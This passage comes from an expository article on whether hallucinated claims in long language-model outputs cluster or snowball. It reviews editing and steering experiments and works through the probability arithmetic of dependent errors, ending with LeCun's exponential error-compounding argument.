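The autocorrelation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and too close to zero to detect at greater distances. The nearest equivalent for Qwen3-8B's mixed answers is the difference between its two rates, 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21, which still includes differences in difficulty. A value of 0.1 makes it unlikely that an early mistake spoils everything after it, and much of that correlation might even come from claims split from the same sentence. The calculation subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it leaves out the clustering that comes from some people being much less familiar to the model than others. That could well be the larger part of the clustering.

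### Steering with a stronger model

Chakrabarti's main evidence for a causal effect comes from an experiment that intervenes while the model is writing. A larger model from the same family processes the same text alongside the model being tested. At each token, a program compares the probabilities that the two models give to every candidate. It intervenes when the larger model favours a token and the smaller model's probability for that token is lower by a much wider margin than usual.

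The program then changes the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens. It makes candidates less likely if their level of disagreement is far from the average in either direction, while keeping the average disagreement between the two models the same. Chakrabarti calls the spread of disagreement "risk" and the average "bias". The idea is that a token drawn from a wide spread can commit the model to a bad path. Narrowing the spread without changing the average is meant to prevent this without simply passing on the larger model's answer.

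With the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from the three families. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed the same length and contained roughly as many claims. On the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, settings meant to widen the spread brought little or no improvement, so the benefit there depends on how the text is disturbed.

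The experiment shows that better token choices at certain points reduce false claims, but it is much less clear that they do so by breaking a chain in which one false claim causes the next. The program intervened on an average of 16 to 48 tokens per answer, so it could have prevented later errors directly, one at a time. It also needs the larger model to decide when to act and which candidates to suppress, and both decisions bring in outside knowledge even if the average disagreement stays fixed. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what such a method could achieve, since a deployed system would have no stronger model to consult. The best setting was also chosen after the results were known, and the Qwen3 and OLMo models had only about 20 source answers each.

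A narrower version of the experiment, in which the program acts only in the gap between a false claim and the next claim, comes closer to answering the causal question. It prevented between 21% and 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and setting. However, Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false in the original run, so the comparison rate is 100% by construction. Any change that makes the model write something else will make some of those claims true. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, a true claim followed half of all false claims without intervention, while the intervention made 33% to 39% of the selected second claims true. The selected cases may be harder than average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A fairer baseline would let the model rewrite the same gap with new random draws and no guidance.

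### Changing what the model has already written

A more direct test is to edit an early claim and let the model continue by itself. The question and the model's knowledge stay the same, so any difference in the later claims must come from the edit.

Zhao and colleagues did this with the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography. In one example, "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" became "born on July 14, 1943". The edits lowered the share of supported claims in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest hardly changed:

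| | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | 92.0% supported | 91.5% supported |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% supported | 91.2% supported |

This is the clearest failure to find snowballing in ordinary factual prose, but the test was mild if the other edits resembled the published example, a false date of birth for Harrison Ford. Little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, whereas a wrong profession would change what the next paragraph is about. GPT-4o was also trained on a great deal of text about Ford, which could outweigh one false date.

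Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, gave 200 obscure factual questions to three models, one of which reasons before it answers. They selected 111 responses that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each response at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of responses with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

The control weakens this evidence of snowballing, because later errors fell just as much when Sadi and colleagues inserted a different wrong fact. Of the 97 answers where the model accepted both edits, 54.6% were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. The models also had very little information about these subjects. When asked directly in a new session, they answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly. By contrast, the models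 tested by Zhang and colleagues could reject most of their own false claims.

Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. Any replacement may interrupt a story that the original fact supported, or the later errors may have been separate inventions that a new continuation happened to avoid. The second explanation fits how they chose the responses. They picked ones in which an early error was followed by more, so almost any new continuation would probably look better. They suggest repeating the experiment with questions that each model can answer correctly on their own, which would be a fairer test of whether an early error suppresses knowledge the model has.

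Another experiment in the same paper shows that text in the prompt can override what a model has learned. Sadi and colleagues placed one false statement among true ones and asked models about it, using facts the models could otherwise answer correctly. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases. Mamba, a model of the same size trained on the same text but with a different architecture, did so in 210. The worked examples in the prompt directed the models to answer only from the text, so the models were partly following instructions. A model writing a biography has no such instruction about its own earlier sentences.

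The best evidence that earlier errors can cause later ones comes from a task with no facts to recall. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models swap A with T and C with G in long DNA sequences. Each correct letter depends only on the matching letter in the prompt, not on earlier letters of the answer. They then corrupted or corrected letters a model had already written and had it produce the next letter again.

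The next letter was more likely to be wrong when the earlier text contained more errors. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than fixing errors raised it. Length had a separate effect, nearly all of it within about the first 67 letters. Since the prompt and the target letter stayed the same, topic difficulty can't explain the result.

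However, a DNA sequence is very different from a biography. The altered letters may have acted as misleading examples of the rule, and the model may have lost track of its position in the sequence after many wrong letters. Amit and colleagues also score answers by position, so one skipped letter shifts every later letter out of alignment. This would make errors cluster in unedited answers even if the model followed the rule perfectly after the skip.

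### Errors near the end

If each error made later ones more likely, errors should become more common towards the end of a text, and they often do. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the error rate at each point in an answer. On the LongFact++ prompts, Qwen3-32B's rate rises from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end (a 153% increase), while Qwen3-0.6B's rises from 63% to about 72% (only a 14% increase).

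The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* refers to these relative increases, which are generally larger for larger models. The pattern is less regular in percentage points, with a rise of 9 points for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. The largest model is also far more accurate than the smallest at both the start and the end of the answer.

A rising error rate doesn't show that early errors cause late ones. Zhao and colleagues also found a decline, with GPT-4o's biographies falling from 94.5% accuracy at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute it mainly to "facts exhaustion", meaning that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details when it has to keep going. In one test, the model wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. The text covering two parts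 was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate when the same parts were compared. In another test, the accuracy of a 200-word section about a person's career stayed near 92.5% whether 100 or 500 words came before it. So accuracy apparently fell because the model ran short of facts it knew well, not because more text came before.

Summaries are a useful comparison because the model has the facts in its prompt and doesn't have to recall them. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to about 30% of the original length. They divided each summary into five equal parts and had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the claims in each part. For Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last.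 Its scores also fell on scientific papers and government reports.

The decline varies by model. Averaged over the eight source lengths, the last part of Llama's summaries scored 8.4 points lower than the earlier parts on a 100-point scale, while the gap for Mistral-7B was 0.7 points. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't inherent to summaries.

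Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to earlier tokens. As they wrote more, most of the models gave more weight to their own output relative to the source, but Mistral didn't. Snowballing requires a model to rely on its own earlier text, although this evidence is only a correlation across a few models. The same shift in attention could also produce late errors when the early text is entirely correct, because the model gives less weight to the source. Splitting the document, summarising each piece separately and merging the results reduced Llama's gap from 10.3 points to 2.0. This keeps the source closer to the text being written, but it also shortens each stretch of writing, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

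Errors that depend only on position are fairly easy to account for in a passage-level score. If claims near the end fail more often because the model has run out of material, a good scorer can give them lower confidence, and the errors might then be independent given those scores. It is harder to account for an early mistake that makes later errors more or less likely, because that effect is present only if the mistake actually occurred in that passage.

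### Do confidence scores register the clusters?

Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. For each prompt, the same model wrote 25 answers. Another model decided whether each answer supported a given claim, contradicted it or did neither. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of answers in these groups, the entropy is

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + q₃ log q₃),

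where an empty group counts as zero. It is zero when all the answers fall into one group and highest when they are evenly divided, so a high value is supposed to warn of a false claim.

Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that came directly after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on these follow-on errors in all four Qwen3 models tested. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.255 on first errors and 0.167 on follow-on errors. There were 10,900 follow-on errors and 2,858 first errors. Chakrabarti concludes that measures based only on a model's own uncertainty are weakest where most of the errors are. If so, a user would see reassuring scores on a run of related false claims, and multiplying those scores would give a badly misleading result.

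But low entropy can mean either that almost all the answers support a claim or that almost none do. The entropy is about 0.17 whether 24 of the 25 answers support the claim and one doesn't mention it, or one supports it and 24 don't mention it. In the first case, the model repeats the same falsehood almost every time, and a confidence score based on the share of supporting answers would be 0.96. In the second, the claim appears in almost no other answer, as one would expect of an invented exhibition by a violinist, and the score would be 0.04. The published averages don't separate these cases, so they don't show whether an agreement score would catch the follow-on errors.

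## How dependence changes the arithmetic

When errors cluster, the average of the claim scores stays correct, but the product is usually too low. Very bad passages are also far more common than they would be if errors were independent. We can calculate these effects exactly for the biography with twenty claims at 0.95. We assume for now that the claim scores are calibrated, so that any error in the passage-level scores comes from dependence alone.

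### The average stays at 0.95

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent. Since Xᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, its expectation is pᵢ, so

E[(X₁ + … + Xₙ) / n] = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n.

Dependence among errors does not change the expected number of false claims, because the claims can be counted without tracking which errors share a biography. An editor with 100 such biographies could count all the wrong birthplaces, then all the wrong schools, and so on, and would get the same total as by counting one biography at a time, about 100 false claims out of 2,000.

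The expected fraction correct is therefore 0.95 no matter how the errors depend on one another. The same is true of the importance-weighted fraction, as long as the weights are fixed in advance.

### The all-correct probability can be anything from 0 to 0.95

A passage can't be entirely correct unless claim i is true, so the all-correct probability is never higher than the smallest pᵢ. In the other direction, the chance that at least one claim is false is never higher than the sum of the separate error rates. Together these give the Fréchet bounds:

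max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P(E = 0) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

For the biography, the error rates add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the probability that all twenty claims are true is between 0 and 0.95. Both extremes are possible. If 95 biographies in 100 are perfect and the other five are wrong in every claim, each claim is true 95% of the time and the probability is 0.95. If every biography has exactly one false claim, equally likely to be any of the twenty, each claim is again true 95% of the time, but no biography is entirely correct. If errors are independent, the probability that all twenty claims are true is 0.358.

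*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that the lower bound is zero whenever the average reliability is at most 1 − 1/n. With twenty claims that threshold is 0.95, so claim scores must be higher than in the running example to guarantee a nonzero chance that the whole passage is correct. At 0.99 per claim, the all-correct probability must lie between 0.80 and 0.99, and the product of the scores is 0.82. The product is always close to the lower bound when the expected number of errors is small. Someone who assumes independence might then greatly underestimate the chance of an error-free passage but can't overestimate it by much.

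### One cause behind many errors

Suppose a model knows nine subjects in ten well, and 99% of its claims about them are true. It knows little about the tenth, and only 59% of its claims about that person are true. Within each group, the errors are independent. The marginal probability is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95,

so a scorer that can't tell the groups apart gives every claim 0.95 and is calibrated. But the all-correct probability is

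0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59²⁰ ≈ 0.736,

about twice the 0.358 that independence gives. Nearly all of it comes from the familiar subjects, because twenty claims at 0.59 are almost never all true. There is still one false claim per biography on average, but a familiar subject gets 0.2 of them and an unfamiliar one 8.2.

| False claims in the biography | Independent errors | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
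| None | 36% | 74% |
| At most one | 74% | 88% |
| At most two | 92% | 90% |
| Five or more | 0.3% | 9.6% |

Assuming that errors are independent can make readers too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on what they need from the text. A lawyer who needs every citation to be right will be too pessimistic. An editor who can fix two errors will be slightly too optimistic. Anyone worried about terrible biographies will be far too optimistic, because these are about 37 times as common as independence predicts.

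Dependence also makes a spot check more informative. If an editor finds one false claim, the chance that the subject is familiar falls from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.18. Each of the other nineteen claims then has a 66% chance of being true. If the errors were independent, that chance would stay at 95%.

The all-correct probability is higher than the product for any mixture of this kind, whatever the numbers. Let Q be the reliability of the claims on a randomly chosen topic. Once the topic is fixed, the claims are independent, so they are all true with probability Qⁿ. Averaging over topics gives E[Qⁿ], while the product of the marginals is (E[Q])ⁿ. The function qⁿ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

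E[Qⁿ] ≥ (E[Q])ⁿ.

With two or more claims, the two sides are equal only if every topic is equally reliable. For two claims, the gap E[Q²] − (E[Q])² is the variance of Q. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) gives an example from engineering. If two components share one unknown reliability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both work with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if each component's reliability is drawn separately. The difference, 1/12, is the variance of the shared reliability.

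The proof assumes that all claims on a topic are equally reliable. The result still holds if their reliabilities differ but rise and fall together from topic to topic. Otherwise, it can fail. Suppose that, for each person a model writes about, its claims are always true for either the person's childhood or their career, with equal probability, and true 90% of the time for the other. A childhood claim and a career claim each have a marginal probability of 0.95, but both are true with probability 0.90, slightly less than 0.95² = 0.9025.

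The same mathematics applies when software engineers have several teams write the same program, hoping that the versions won't fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) prove that versions fail independently only if the share of programmers whose version would fail is the same for practically every input. For two versions, the excess chance of failing together is the variance of that share across inputs. Programs written by AI show the effect too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected under independence.

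Eckhardt and Lee saw correlated failures as a problem because a backup is useless if it fails at the same time as the main system. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.30 between their failures. Compared with independence, the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.8% to 8.3%. Like a chain of steps, a passage that has to be entirely correct fails if any part of it is wrong, so concentrating the errors makes it more likely to be correct.

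### Twenty claims that vary like three

The average estimates the fraction correct without bias, but it doesn't show how far a particular biography may be from 0.95. That depends on the variance. Suppose every claim has the same marginal probability p and every pair of claims has the same correlation r. The variance of the sum X₁ + … + Xₙ contains n variances, each equal to p(1 − p), and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives

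Var(fraction correct) = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The first factor is the variance under independence, and the second is how much dependence inflates it. In the shared-cause example, the covariance between two claims is the variance of Q, which is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.59)² = 0.0144. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.0475 gives r ≈ 0.303. The inflation factor is 1 + 19 × 0.303 ≈ 6.8, so the standard deviation of the fraction correct rises from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points.

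The effective number of claims expresses the same thing as a sample size:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For the biography, the effective number is 20 / 6.8, or about 3. Adding claims would barely raise it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. A correlation confined to neighbouring claims reduces the effective number much less. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.1 and all other pairs have none, the average over all pairs is only 0.01 and the effective number is about 17. Zhao and colleagues measured roughly this pattern within GPT-4o's biographies.

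Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from one household. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models that each labelled the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example as contradictory. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one. A researcher with checked passages can look for the same sign of dependence, which is more passages with no errors and more with many errors than independence would predict.

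The effective number describes only the spread of the fraction correct. Using it as an exponent gives the wrong probability that every claim is correct. For the biography, an exponent of three gives 0.95³, or about 0.86, but the all-correct probability is 0.74, which corresponds to an exponent of about 6. The equivalent number of independent claims therefore depends on the quantity being calculated.

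### When one error leads to the next

Snowballing needs a different model. Suppose the model knows all its subjects equally well, but a claim is false with probability 0.05 after a true claim and 0.25 after a false one. If e is the long-run error rate, then

e = 0.05(1 − e) + 0.25e,

which gives e = 0.0625. Let the first claim also have an error rate of 0.0625, so that every claim has the same marginal probability of being true, 0.9375. The expected fraction correct is then slightly lower than in the earlier examples.

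The chain rule of probability gives the all-correct probability exactly, with no assumption of independence:

P(all true) = P(X₁ = 1) × P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1) × … × P(Xₙ = 1 | X₁ = … = Xₙ₋₁ = 1).

Each factor is the probability that a claim is true given that all the claims before it are true. This probability is 0.9375 for the first claim and 0.95 for each of the other nineteen, so the probability that all twenty are correct is 0.9375 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.354. Assuming independence and multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.9375²⁰ ≈ 0.275, which is again too low.

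The calculation does not use the error rate after a false claim, 0.25, because that rate applies only once the passage already contains an error. Suppose that rate were 0.9 and the first claim's error rate stayed the same. The average number of false claims would rise from 1.25 to 4.9, and the expected fraction correct would fall from 0.94 to 0.75, but the all-correct probability would still be 0.354. The product of the marginals would fall to about 0.003, because most of the later claims would now be in passages that already contained an error.

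For any chain of this kind, the product of the marginals understates the probability that a passage is free of errors. Let a be the error rate after a true claim and b the higher rate after a false one. A claim's marginal error rate is an average of a and b, so it is at least a. The product therefore uses rates that are too high for a passage with no errors so far, where the next claim's error rate is a.

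Probabilities can be multiplied even when errors are dependent, provided each one is conditional on the outcomes before it. Li proves that if each step's error rate is at most αₖ when all earlier steps are correct, the chance of no errors is at least (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₙ), however the errors depend on one another. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) also uses the chain rule, for a system that drafts and checks analyses of medical data. It multiplies the chance that a draft is wrong, the chance that automatic checks pass a wrong draft, and the chance that a second model accepts a wrong draft that has passed.

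Ordinary calibration doesn't provide these conditional rates, because it pools claims that follow errors with claims that don't. A researcher with checked passages could estimate the rates by using only the claims up to and including the first false one in each passage. The rates may also depend on position. In the shared-cause example, the chance that the next claim is true rises from 0.95 at the start to 0.965 after one true claim and about 0.99 by the tenth, because a run of true claims makes it more likely that the subject is familiar.

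### Can a cascade make a clean passage less likely than the product?

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) are engineers at a heating and cooling company who use language models to produce things like parts lists and project plans. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, they start with pⁿ as the probability that every item is correct, which gives 0.35 for ten items at 0.9 each, and rightly warn that this assumes independence. They write that the true probability can be lower "when errors cluster (one wrong assumption produces a cascade)", such as when a model misreads a constraint early on and every item that depends on it fails.

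When an early mistake causes later ones, the probability that every item in a list is correct does not fall below pⁿ on either natural reading of p. If p is the overall share of items that are correct, the cascade raises that probability above pⁿ. In the extreme case, one early step determines whether all the items are right or all are wrong. With ten items and p = 0.9, 90% of lists are then entirely right and 10% are entirely wrong, so the all-correct probability is 0.9 rather than 0.35. If p is instead the accuracy of an item when all the earlier ones are right, the chain rule gives exactly pⁿ, however many errors follow the first.

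A cascade lowers the expected fraction correct if the accuracy before the first mistake stays the same, which may be the source of the confusion. Freeman and colleagues add that the true probability can be higher than pⁿ when one correct step constrains many later items. This is the same dependence, since items that fail together also succeed together. Freeman and colleagues use the formula only as an aid to intuition and didn't measure how errors were correlated, so their experiments don't depend on this point.

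Their statement could still be true of some other pattern that looks like clustering. Li constructs two patterns for three events that each happen half the time. Here they are as two collections of passages with three claims each:

| False claims | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% |

In both collections, every claim is true half the time and every pair of claims has a correlation of 0.08. If the claims were independent, 12.5% of passages would be entirely correct. In fact, 27% are in collection A and only 4% are in collection B. So even when every pair of claims is positively correlated, multiplying the claim probabilities doesn't always underestimate how many passages are entirely correct. Measuring the pairwise correlations more accurately wouldn't help, because they are the same in both collections.

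The probability that a whole passage is true is at least the product of its claims' marginal probabilities if each claim is at least as likely to be true when all earlier claims are true as it is on average. Every factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as the matching marginal. Shared ignorance and snowballing, as modelled above, both satisfy this condition. Collection B doesn't, because when its first two claims are true, the third is true only 0.04 / 0.27 = 15% of the time.

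An older and stronger condition also guarantees the result. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) call a set of variables "associated" if the covariance is at least zero between any two quantities that are calculated from the variables and never decrease when one of them increases. They prove that if true-or-false variables are associated, the chance that all are true is at least the product of their separate chances of being true, and the chance that all are false is at least the product of their separate error rates. They apply this mainly to machines that break down and get repaired, which they model with chains much like the snowballing one. Such a chain is associated if the chance of "true after true" and the chance of "false after false" add up to at least 1. The snowballing example meets this condition, since 0.95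 + 0.25 = 1.20.

### When the product is too high

The sign reverses when one claim being true makes others less likely to be true, as with two birth years for one person. Lists are probably a more common case. Suppose a model can produce ten titles for a playwright, eight of them real, and picks five different ones at random. Each title on the list has a 0.8 chance of being real, and multiplying gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. But every real title it uses leaves fewer real ones to choose from, so the chance that all five are real is

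(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) × (5/7) × (4/6) ≈ 0.22.

If the list has nine titles, the product of the individual probabilities is 0.13, but the probability that all nine are real is zero, because only eight real titles exist. *Negative Association of Random Variables* (Joag-Dev and Proschan) shows that drawing without replacement always produces this kind of negative dependence.

A self-correcting model would have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the error rate is 0.05 after a true claim but only 0.01 after a false one, perhaps because the model becomes more cautious. The long-run error rate is then 0.048. For twenty claims, multiplying the individual probabilities of being correct gives 0.373, while the probability that all twenty are correct is 0.359.

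Positive and negative dependence can occur in the same passage. The model may know some playwrights much better than others, which pushes the true probability that every claim is correct above the product of the individual probabilities. It may also run out of real titles for each playwright, which pushes the true probability below the product. When the expected number of errors is well below one, the Fréchet bounds limit how far negative dependence can lower the probability.

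### What a better scorer would remove

The shared-cause example assumed a scorer that gives every claim 0.95. Suppose instead that a scorer gave 0.99 to every claim about a subject familiar to the model and 0.59 to every claim about an unfamiliar one. Within each group the errors are independent, so multiplying the claim scores would give the correct probability that a passage has no errors, which is 0.82 for a familiar subject and practically zero for an unfamiliar one. Averaged over all the biographies, this probability would be 0.74, which matches the actual share of biographies without errors.

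The errors are just as clustered as before. The difference is that the scores now account for the clustering, so no residual dependence is left. Let S stand for all the scores in a passage, and suppose that each score sᵢ is the true probability of claim i given S. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, then splits the dependence between any two claims in two:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) + E[Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | S)].

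The first term is the dependence that the scores reflect by rising and falling together from passage to passage. The second is the residual dependence.

A real scorer would probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose it identifies familiar and unfamiliar subjects correctly nine times in ten. To be calibrated, it should assign a confidence of 0.985 to claims about subjects it classifies as familiar and 0.79 to the rest.

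| Scorer | Scores it gives | Average product | Covariance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the subjects apart | 0.95 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.985 or 0.79 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Always right | 0.99 or 0.59 | 0.74 | 0% |

The actual all-correct probability is 0.74 in every row. The middle scorer leaves most of the covariance in place, although it seems quite good, and its mistakes are concentrated in the passages with low scores. Half of the subjects it labels unfamiliar are actually familiar, because familiar subjects are much more common. For this group, multiplying the claim scores gives 0.79²⁰, or about 0.01, while 41% of the biographies are entirely correct. The product is right if a score of 0.79 means that each claim independently has a 21% chance of being false, but not if the score averages over two very different situations that the scorer fails to separate.

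It is not yet known how much dependence a scorer could remove in practice for long text, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kohli sorted items into three difficulty levels by how much human annotators disagreed about them, then calculated how accurate a majority vote of the nine models would be if their errors were independent within each level. The actual vote was 22 percentage points less accurate, and differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. With ten levels, they explained 13.5%. However, human disagreement may be a poor measure of how hard an item is for a model.

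Li tested the cause of dependence more directly, in a system where a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Errors at the two stages were about as strongly related whether one model handled both stages or different models did. The relation disappeared when Li paired the first stage of one item with the second stage of another. So the dependence came from some items being harder than others, and a good enough measure of difficulty could capture it.

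Snowballing is harder to remove this way, because a scorer would need to know whether an earlier claim is false, which is what it is trying to estimate. The chain rule avoids this problem. If each claim's score is the probability that it is true given that all earlier claims are true, the product of the scores is exactly the probability that every claim is true, and the scorer doesn't need to know where the errors are. Agreement scores don't estimate this conditional probability because they ignore the earlier text, and token probabilities don't because they measure wording rather than truth.

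The scores alone can't show how much residual dependence there is, so someone has to check whole passages. If the product of the scores is about 0.4 for each passage in a group, and far more than 40% of the passages have no errors, then either residual dependence is present or the individual scores are too low.

### Small errors in the scores become large ones in the product

So far the scores have been calibrated. If a scorer gives 0.97 to claims that are true 95% of the time, the average is too high by only two percentage points. But for twenty claims with independent errors, the product is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.544 instead of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358, which is nearly 19 points too high. Each claim inflates the product by a factor of 0.97/0.95, which compounds to about 1.5 over twenty claims and 2.3 over forty.

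Most of the scorers tested by Bouchard et al. and *Atomic Calibration* were off by ten percentage points or more. If claims scored 0.95 are correct only 85% of the time, the product of twenty such scores is 0.358, but the probability that all twenty claims are correct, assuming independence, is 0.039. The product is too high by a factor of nine, even though the average score is off by only ten points.

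Overconfident scores make the product too high, while positive dependence makes it too low, so the two errors can cancel. In the shared-cause example, the all-correct probability is 0.74. If a scorer gave every claim 0.985 instead of the correct 0.95, the product would be almost exactly the same. It would look well calibrated on biographies like these, and correcting the individual scores would make it much less accurate. The errors would no longer cancel for biographies of a different length. With five claims, the same scores give a product of 0.93, while the all-correct probability is 0.86.

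## Does reliability fall exponentially with length?

If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 36% for 20 claims and only 0.6% for 100. AI researcher Yann LeCun has used the same calculation to argue that long answers from language models will inevitably contain errors. Critics have disputed nearly every premise of his argument, but some of their objections matter much less than others for a factual passage.

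### LeCun's formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite the argument from slides LeCun showed at a New York University debate in March 2023, including one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, defines e as the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

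P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun concludes that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. A few paragraphs can run to 700 tokens.

LeCun's slide also refers to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. Dziri and colleagues also proved that if a task needs n separate steps, each step fails independently with the same probability, and wrong steps rarely combine into a right answer, then the chance of failure approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

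The simple formula has up to four premises:

- The error rate is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent.
- The text never recovers from an error.
- Only one output counts as correct.

LeCun doesn't need the last assumption, because he speaks of a set of correct answers, but one of the proofs by Dziri and colleagues does assume a single valid line of reasoning. He has also been open about the second assumption, independence, calling it "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

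He could drop the assumption of independence, because the argument needs only a positive lower bound on the error rate. If the next step fails with probability at least ε whenever everything before it is correct, then by the chain rule the chance that a text of n steps is error-free is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, however the errors depend on one another.

In a forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter called Razied gives a reason to expect such a floor. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. Each token it adds takes that text slightly further from its training text. In a chess commentary, for example, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to correct it and continues as if the queen were gone.

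Razied supports this with a proof that, as a model's texts get longer, they become exponentially less probable as samples of human writing than real human texts of the same length. The original poster replies that the model only needs to make sense, not reproduce human text. That seems right for facts too, since a biography can be very unlikely as a piece of human writing and still be true.

### A few risky tokens

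The error rate is clearly not the same for every token. In "She was born in 1931.", the year is risky and the full stop is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide a text's n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge of the world, and n − k others. Each group has its own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

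In a measurement by Fang and colleagues, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Suppose a 1,000-token text has 90 of these key tokens, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 910 tokens have an error rate of 0.001%. If errors are independent, the probability that every token is correct is 0.99⁹⁰ × 0.99999⁹¹⁰, or about 0.40. With a 1% error rate for all 1,000 tokens, it would be about 0.00004.

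That looks like a huge improvement, but it comes entirely from using a lower average error rate. The average over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.09%, and putting that single rate into LeCun's formula also gives 0.40. Separating risky tokens from safe ones makes almost no difference at a given length. It matters only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as this table shows for a text four times as long:

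| How key tokens grow | Key tokens in 4,000 | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 360 | 3% |
| With the square root of length | 180 | 16% |
| With the logarithm of length | 108 | 32% |
| Not at all after the first 1,000 | 90 | 39% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow slowly with length, perhaps stopping once a text has settled its main facts. Their evidence is thin. They describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, but a stable share means that key tokens grow in proportion to length, so reliability still falls exponentially. They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that a model needs to look back at very little of the earlier text, not that it has few new facts to get right. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted their reliability model to data.

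A biography probably belongs in the first row, because it keeps introducing new facts. A long essay that works out the consequences of one idea might be closer to the last row, and so might a biography padded with obvious statements.

### Errors planted in the history

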